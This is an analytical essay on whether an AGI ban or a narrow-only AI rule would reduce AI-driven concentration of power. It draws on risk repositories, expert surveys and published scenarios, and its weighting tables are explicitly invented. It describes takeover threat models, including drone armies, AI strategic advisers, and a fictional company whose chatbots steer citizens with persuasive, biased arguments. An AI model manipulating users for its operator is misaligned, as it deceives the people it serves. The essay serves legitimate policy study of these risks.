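Researchers who list the risks of AI mean very different things by concentrated power. Some mean the cameras and censors that governments already have, and an AGI ban would leave much of that danger to be addressed by rules on how AI is used. Others mean a company whose machines can do nearly every job on Earth, and a ban would leave very little of that danger for such rules to address.

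By 2023, writers on catastrophic risk were arguing that surveillance, persuasion and autonomous weapons could let a small group lock in its control without needing millions of willing officials, and that an AI leader, unlike a human dictator, would be hard to kill. They also argued that governments might bring this about by overreacting to threats, for example by keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands to stop terrorists from making bioweapons with it. An AGI ban would rule out the AI leader but leave the surveillance and many of the weapons legal. If governments kept the banned systems for themselves, the ban could also make such an overreaction more likely.

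### What the lists count as concentrated power

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sorts the more than 1,700 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, drawn from 74 earlier frameworks, into 24 groups. Its entry for power centralisation covers power and resources accumulating with those who own or have access to powerful AI systems. Surveillance, censorship and propaganda have a separate entry, and autonomous weapons share one with cyberattacks. Anyone who read only the entry on power would miss most of the AI tools a dictator can already buy, and would probably overestimate how much an AGI ban could reduce the risk of concentrated power.

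The entry also treats unequal wealth as part of the same problem. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* draws on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants, even when others resist. A company whose owners become very rich doesn't automatically have that ability, but one that can stop a government from taxing or regulating it does.

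*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI for policymakers. It has sections on cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation, job losses and loss of control, but none on concentrated power, although Hadshar and Davidson were among the writers and an Indian minister mentioned the subject in a foreword. This may be partly because the 2026 edition covers risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI, which excludes a national camera network. The report does cover automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI system's output without checking it enough. Under either ban, an officer who approves every name a program suggests would still be little check on it.

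Bengio and colleagues also classify AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt it to related tasks such as predicting how proteins interact. Aguirre used AlphaFold as an example of a system that isn't general. A rule allowing only narrow AI would, under Bengio and colleagues' wider definition, forbid useful biology software without hindering dictators.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes how companies and states could each concentrate power, and much of this has already begun without general AI. Companies with more users collect more data, build better models and attract still more users. Governments watch people more closely, hand regulatory decisions to software and buy surveillance equipment from abroad. If Grey and Segerie are right, most of the concentration under way would continue under an AGI ban.

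### What experts expect by 2030

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 how much harm the risks in the MIT repository might do by 2030. Over three rounds, the experts read one another's anonymous reasons and could change their answers. On average, they gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no new precautions, and 11% if they took practical, cost-effective ones.

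About 61% of the estimated risk would survive those precautions. The equivalent figure is 57% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 42% for competition between developers, which suggests the experts thought concentrated power was somewhat harder to prevent. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often in the best position to profit from it.

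We can't use the 61% to estimate the effect of a ban, though. Saeri and colleagues described the precautions only briefly, so each expert may have imagined different ones, and the estimates don't separate narrow from general AI. A catastrophe could also mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy, so an AI monopoly could count as one by costing its customers $100 billion, even if nobody lost the vote.

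Lawmakers seem to have paid the problem little attention. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used language models to sort a collection of AI governance documents by risk, and power centralisation was among the five risk groups with the least coverage. Its *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that guardrails on AI models may not be enough where the risk comes from market concentration or machines replacing workers. Competition policy and labour protections could help there, with or without a ban.

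### Warnings that assume general AI

The four tools that worry Amodei most are autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. Governments already have versions of all four, but he was describing what they could do with powerful AI, a term he defined at the start of his essay. Someone who reads only the list could easily mistake it for a warning about today's drones and cameras.

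Amodei's surveillance system could "compromise any computer system in the world". It would have to find flaws in the different software that phones, banks and foreign ministries run, and keep finding new ones as engineers fixed the old. A face matcher can't do any of this. But a government that only wants its own citizens' messages can often order phone companies to hand them over instead. Amodei also pointed out that the US government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the constitution, and that AI could transcribe them and piece together people's loyalties. An ordinary language model could do much of this, so this kind of surveillance would survive an AGI ban.

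He imagined millions or billions of armed drones that could follow every citizen. Powerful AI would control them locally, and an even more powerful system would coordinate them across the world. An AGI ban would forbid that system but leave simpler drones legal. Because simpler drones also reduce the number of soldiers a ruler needs, much of his fear about too few "fingers on the button" would remain.

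On propaganda, Amodei took people's attachment to AI "girlfriends" as a sign of what stronger models might do after years of daily contact. Companion chatbots would stay legal under an AGI ban, but it is much less certain that they could brainwash anyone. Eight weeks of hidden argument barely changed opinions in the experiment by Velez and colleagues.

The strategic adviser is what Amodei called a "virtual Bismarck", after the Prussian statesman who united Germany. It would invent new tools and plan how to use the others. An AGI ban could miss it, because even a brilliant adviser isn't autonomous if it only answers questions.

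Hadshar was more explicit about general AI in her 80,000 Hours profile. She described three routes to extreme concentration. People could use a huge AI workforce to seize control of a government (a power grab), become rich enough to bypass governments (economic forces), or keep others from understanding what is happening and organising against it (epistemic interference).

Her invented scenario combines all three. A company called Apex AI automates its own research in 2029. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and Apex holds three of the nine seats on the council that runs American AI development. When the president proposes blocking one of its mergers, the council's models predict economic collapse. Citizens who ask their chatbots about the merger get persuasive arguments that it serves the national interest.

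Under an AGI ban, Apex couldn't replace most workers, so it would have neither the enormous revenue nor the runaway lead. It could still sell a biased chatbot, but Hadshar thought such epistemic interference probably wouldn't lead to extreme concentration by itself. The ban would therefore remove most of the danger in this story.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes several kinds of bad outcomes in the Windows on Theory post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*. One is a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter", made up of AI tax inspectors that would never leak, resign or refuse to go after a president's opponents. The phrase echoes Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", but inspecting tax returns doesn't require genius. A much simpler program could search opponents' returns for mistakes, as in the earlier example, though people would still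 have to bring the cases.

Some of Barak's other reasons for concern would remain under any ban on AI systems. Existing laws weren't written for software that can identify anonymous writers or watch everyone at once, and legislatures and courts have been slower than presidents and ministries to adapt to AI. He was less worried about a permanent underclass because he expects that, as long as democracy survives, voters will force governments to deal with widespread economic hardship.

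### The entries under each ban

Here a danger "survives" if tools the ban allows are enough for most of it, "shrinks" if a weaker version remains, and is "removed" if it needs something the ban forbids. These judgements assume that governments also obey the ban.

| Source | Danger | AGI ban | Narrow-only rule | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | "concentration of power and resources" | Shrinks | Shrinks | AI companies can still grow large, but can't replace most workers |
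| MIT AI Risk Initiative | "automated censorship and propaganda" | Survives | Shrinks | Filters and feeds can be narrow, but persuasive chatbots can't |
| Bengio and colleagues | "automation bias" | Survives | Survives | People also trust narrow systems too easily |
| Grey and Segerie | "AI-powered surveillance and automated governance" | Survives | Survives | Face matching, linked records and simple rules stay legal |
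| Grey and Segerie | "more data leads to better models" | Survives | Shrinks | Only the narrow-only rule closes the market for language models |
| Amodei | "an unbeatable army" | Shrinks | Shrinks | Drones stay legal, but the AI that would command them all doesn't |
| Amodei | "a complete list of anyone who disagrees with the government" | Shrinks | Shrinks | Police can still collect messages, but need a language model to read them well |
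| Amodei | "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people" | Shrinks | Removed | It depends on a chatbot that can talk about anything |
| Amodei | "virtual Bismarck" | Survives if it only advises | Removed | Strategy is too broad for a single-task system |
| 80,000 Hours | A power grab "using just AI workforces" | Shrinks | Shrinks | A few drones might seize a capital, but people would have to run the country |
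| 80,000 Hours | "making the electorate economically irrelevant" | Shrinks | Shrinks | Machines replace some workers, but the state still needs the rest |
| 80,000 Hours | "Outgrowing the world" | Removed | Removed | No company could expand into every industry without general AI |
| 80,000 Hours | "Biased AI advisors" | Survives | Removed | Present-day chatbots can already give biased advice |
| Windows on Theory | Officials' replacements that "would not leak, whistleblow, or resign" | Shrinks | Shrinks | Software can pick the targets, but people must prosecute them |
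| Windows on Theory | "Geopolitical shift toward authoritarianism" | Shrinks | Shrinks | Dictatorships lose the most powerful AI too, but would gain if only democracies obeyed |
| Windows on Theory | A "hot mess" of many smaller failures | Shrinks | Shrinks | Fewer sudden changes happen at once |

An AGI ban removes only one of the 16 listed dangers, but that one is a company or country growing richer than the rest of the world combined, so the number of dangers removed is a poor measure of the ban's effect.

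### Why there is no single percentage

A better measure would weight each danger by how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Nobody has reliable figures for either, so the weights and surviving shares in this example are invented. They apply to an AGI ban that binds states as well as companies.

| Route | Share that survives | Weight for reader A | Weight for reader B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
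| Entrenched autocracy | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| Erosion of a democracy | 60% | 25% | 10% |
| Coup by a tiny group | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| Economic dominance by one firm | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| **Total risk left** | | **46%** | **26%** |

The surviving shares are higher where legal tools do most of the work, and lower where the outcome depends on replacing most human workers.

Each total is the sum of the surviving shares multiplied by their weights. Reader A's total is 24 + 15 + 5 + 2 = 46. Reader B, who cares most about permanent global rule, has a total of 8 + 6 + 8 + 4 = 26.

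The two readers can differ even if they agree on how likely each outcome is. Suppose both think the relative chances are 30, 25, 25 and 20, in the order of the table. Reader A considers all four outcomes equally bad. Reader B considers the erosion of a democracy 1.2 times as bad as an entrenched autocracy, a coup by a tiny group 4.8 times as bad, and economic dominance six times as bad. Multiplying chance by harm gives B 30, 30, 120 and 120, or 10%, 10%, 40% and 40% of the total.

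B has more reason to worry than A after the ban, even though B's percentage is lower. In the same units, the ban reduces A's total from 100 to 46 and B's from 300 to 78.

Grey and Segerie's categories show why people might weight the outcomes so differently. They call a disaster catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of humanity but people can eventually recover. One of their examples is the use of AI surveillance to control hundreds of millions of people. They class a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential, because humanity would never recover its full potential.

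The surviving share also depends on whether one counts regimes or the years they last. Suppose there are ten autocracies with AI. Without a ban, two get general AI and last 1,000 years on average, while eight use narrow tools and last 42 years, the earlier table's figure for a regime with more digital repression. With a ban, all ten last 42 years. The whole risk survives if one counts regimes, because there are still ten. If one counts years, 18% survives, because total years of autocratic rule fall from 2,336 to 420.

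Adding up the separate routes may be a mistake. Hadshar thought power grabs, wealth and epistemic interference could reinforce one another, though the experts she talked to disagreed about which matters most. If extreme concentration needs all three, and a ban independently halves the chance of each, one-eighth of the risk remains. If any one of them is enough and each is fairly unlikely, about half remains. People may also switch routes, so someone who can't build an AI workforce might put more effort into buying television stations.

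### If governments exempt themselves

The totals change a great deal if the ban binds companies but not states. A ruler could then use general AI to run ministries and command weapons, so nearly all the risk from autocracy would survive, along with most of the risk from coups. With invented shares again:

| Route | AGI ban on everyone | AGI ban that exempts states | Narrow-only rule on everyone |
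| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entrenched autocracy | 80% | 100% | 70% |
| Erosion of a democracy | 60% | 90% | 45% |
| Coup by a tiny group | 20% | 70% | 15% |
| Economic dominance by one firm | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| **Total for reader A** | **46%** | **72%** | **37%** |
| **Total for reader B** | **26%** | **51%** | **20%** |

The exemption nearly doubles the risk left for reader B. It could also make war more likely. In one scenario in the Windows on Theory essay, the US government stops the public release of new models after a terrorist group uses AI in an attack. The best AI is then used only for national security and for research inside the companies that make it. China starts a secret programme of its own, each side hears rumours about the other, and one eventually strikes first because it expects to lose its lead.

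Moving from an AGI ban to a narrow-only rule reduces the total by only nine points for reader A and about six for reader B. Enforcement could cancel out that reduction, because a narrow-only rule needs more intrusive inspections. Barak warned that very intrusive checks on AI development might themselves concentrate power. He also thought a pause could protect the leading AI companies from new competitors.

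A narrow-only rule would also take useful tools from the people who keep rulers in check. Barak wants courts, legislatures and journalists to have strong AI, partly because officials can't hide wrongdoing from it among huge numbers of documents. An AI monitor could also read classified files and then have its memory erased, unlike a human inspector. An AGI ban would still let investigators ask a general model to do this work, but a narrow-only rule would leave them with keyword searches and much slower reading.

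### The case that most of the risk survives

Most people already live in countries without free and fair elections, and their governments can buy most of the tools that make opposition harder. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that AI can change who has power without acting independently, and an AGI ban would still allow systems that don't act independently.

Even a local, temporary tyranny can have lasting effects. Grey and Segerie pointed out that women's suffrage and the abolition of slavery both required people to challenge those in power, and that such movements might have failed under perfect surveillance. Real surveillance is far from perfect, but a government that used it to break up one generation's movement might still delay a reform by decades.

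Rival countries may not help the people inside a dictatorship either. Amodei worried that even if no country could conquer the others, the world might split into autocratic blocs that each repress their own population, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He was thinking of powerful AI, but a weaker form of this outcome needs only police tools that dictatorships already share and sell.

Those most likely to misuse AI may also be the hardest to hold to a ban. Amodei ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest concern, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. All except the companies are governments, or parties that control one, and would have to enforce the ban against themselves.

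### The case that most of it goes

Hadshar gave three reasons why extreme concentration of power would be hard to reverse. If machines did all the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings would achieve nothing. A government run by AI systems could preserve a dictator's values after his death. A single world power would have no foreign enemies. A ban that states obeyed would remove the first two conditions, so workers could still put pressure on rulers by striking, and a dictator's successors could still change course. It would also make world domination much less likely, so rulers would probably still have rivals abroad.

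A ban would also prevent the runaway lead that makes many of these scenarios possible. Hadshar thought a developer with such a lead could earn trillions of dollars a year and perhaps claim resources in space before anyone else. She called these economic routes to power speculative, but even a small chance matters a great deal to someone who thinks the result could last for centuries.

The dangers that remained after a ban would be more familiar. Hadshar noted that democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship and that mature ones almost never have coups. Narrow AI may make both more likely, but some of what has helped people resist before would still help, such as a police chief refusing to track phones or soldiers hesitating outside parliament.

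This case depends on general AI becoming as powerful as Hadshar feared, and she accepted that it might not. AI might not speed up AI research enough for one company to keep its lead. Competition might give most people access to similar models, and governments might share out the gains. The total risk would then be much smaller, and close to 100% of it would survive the ban.
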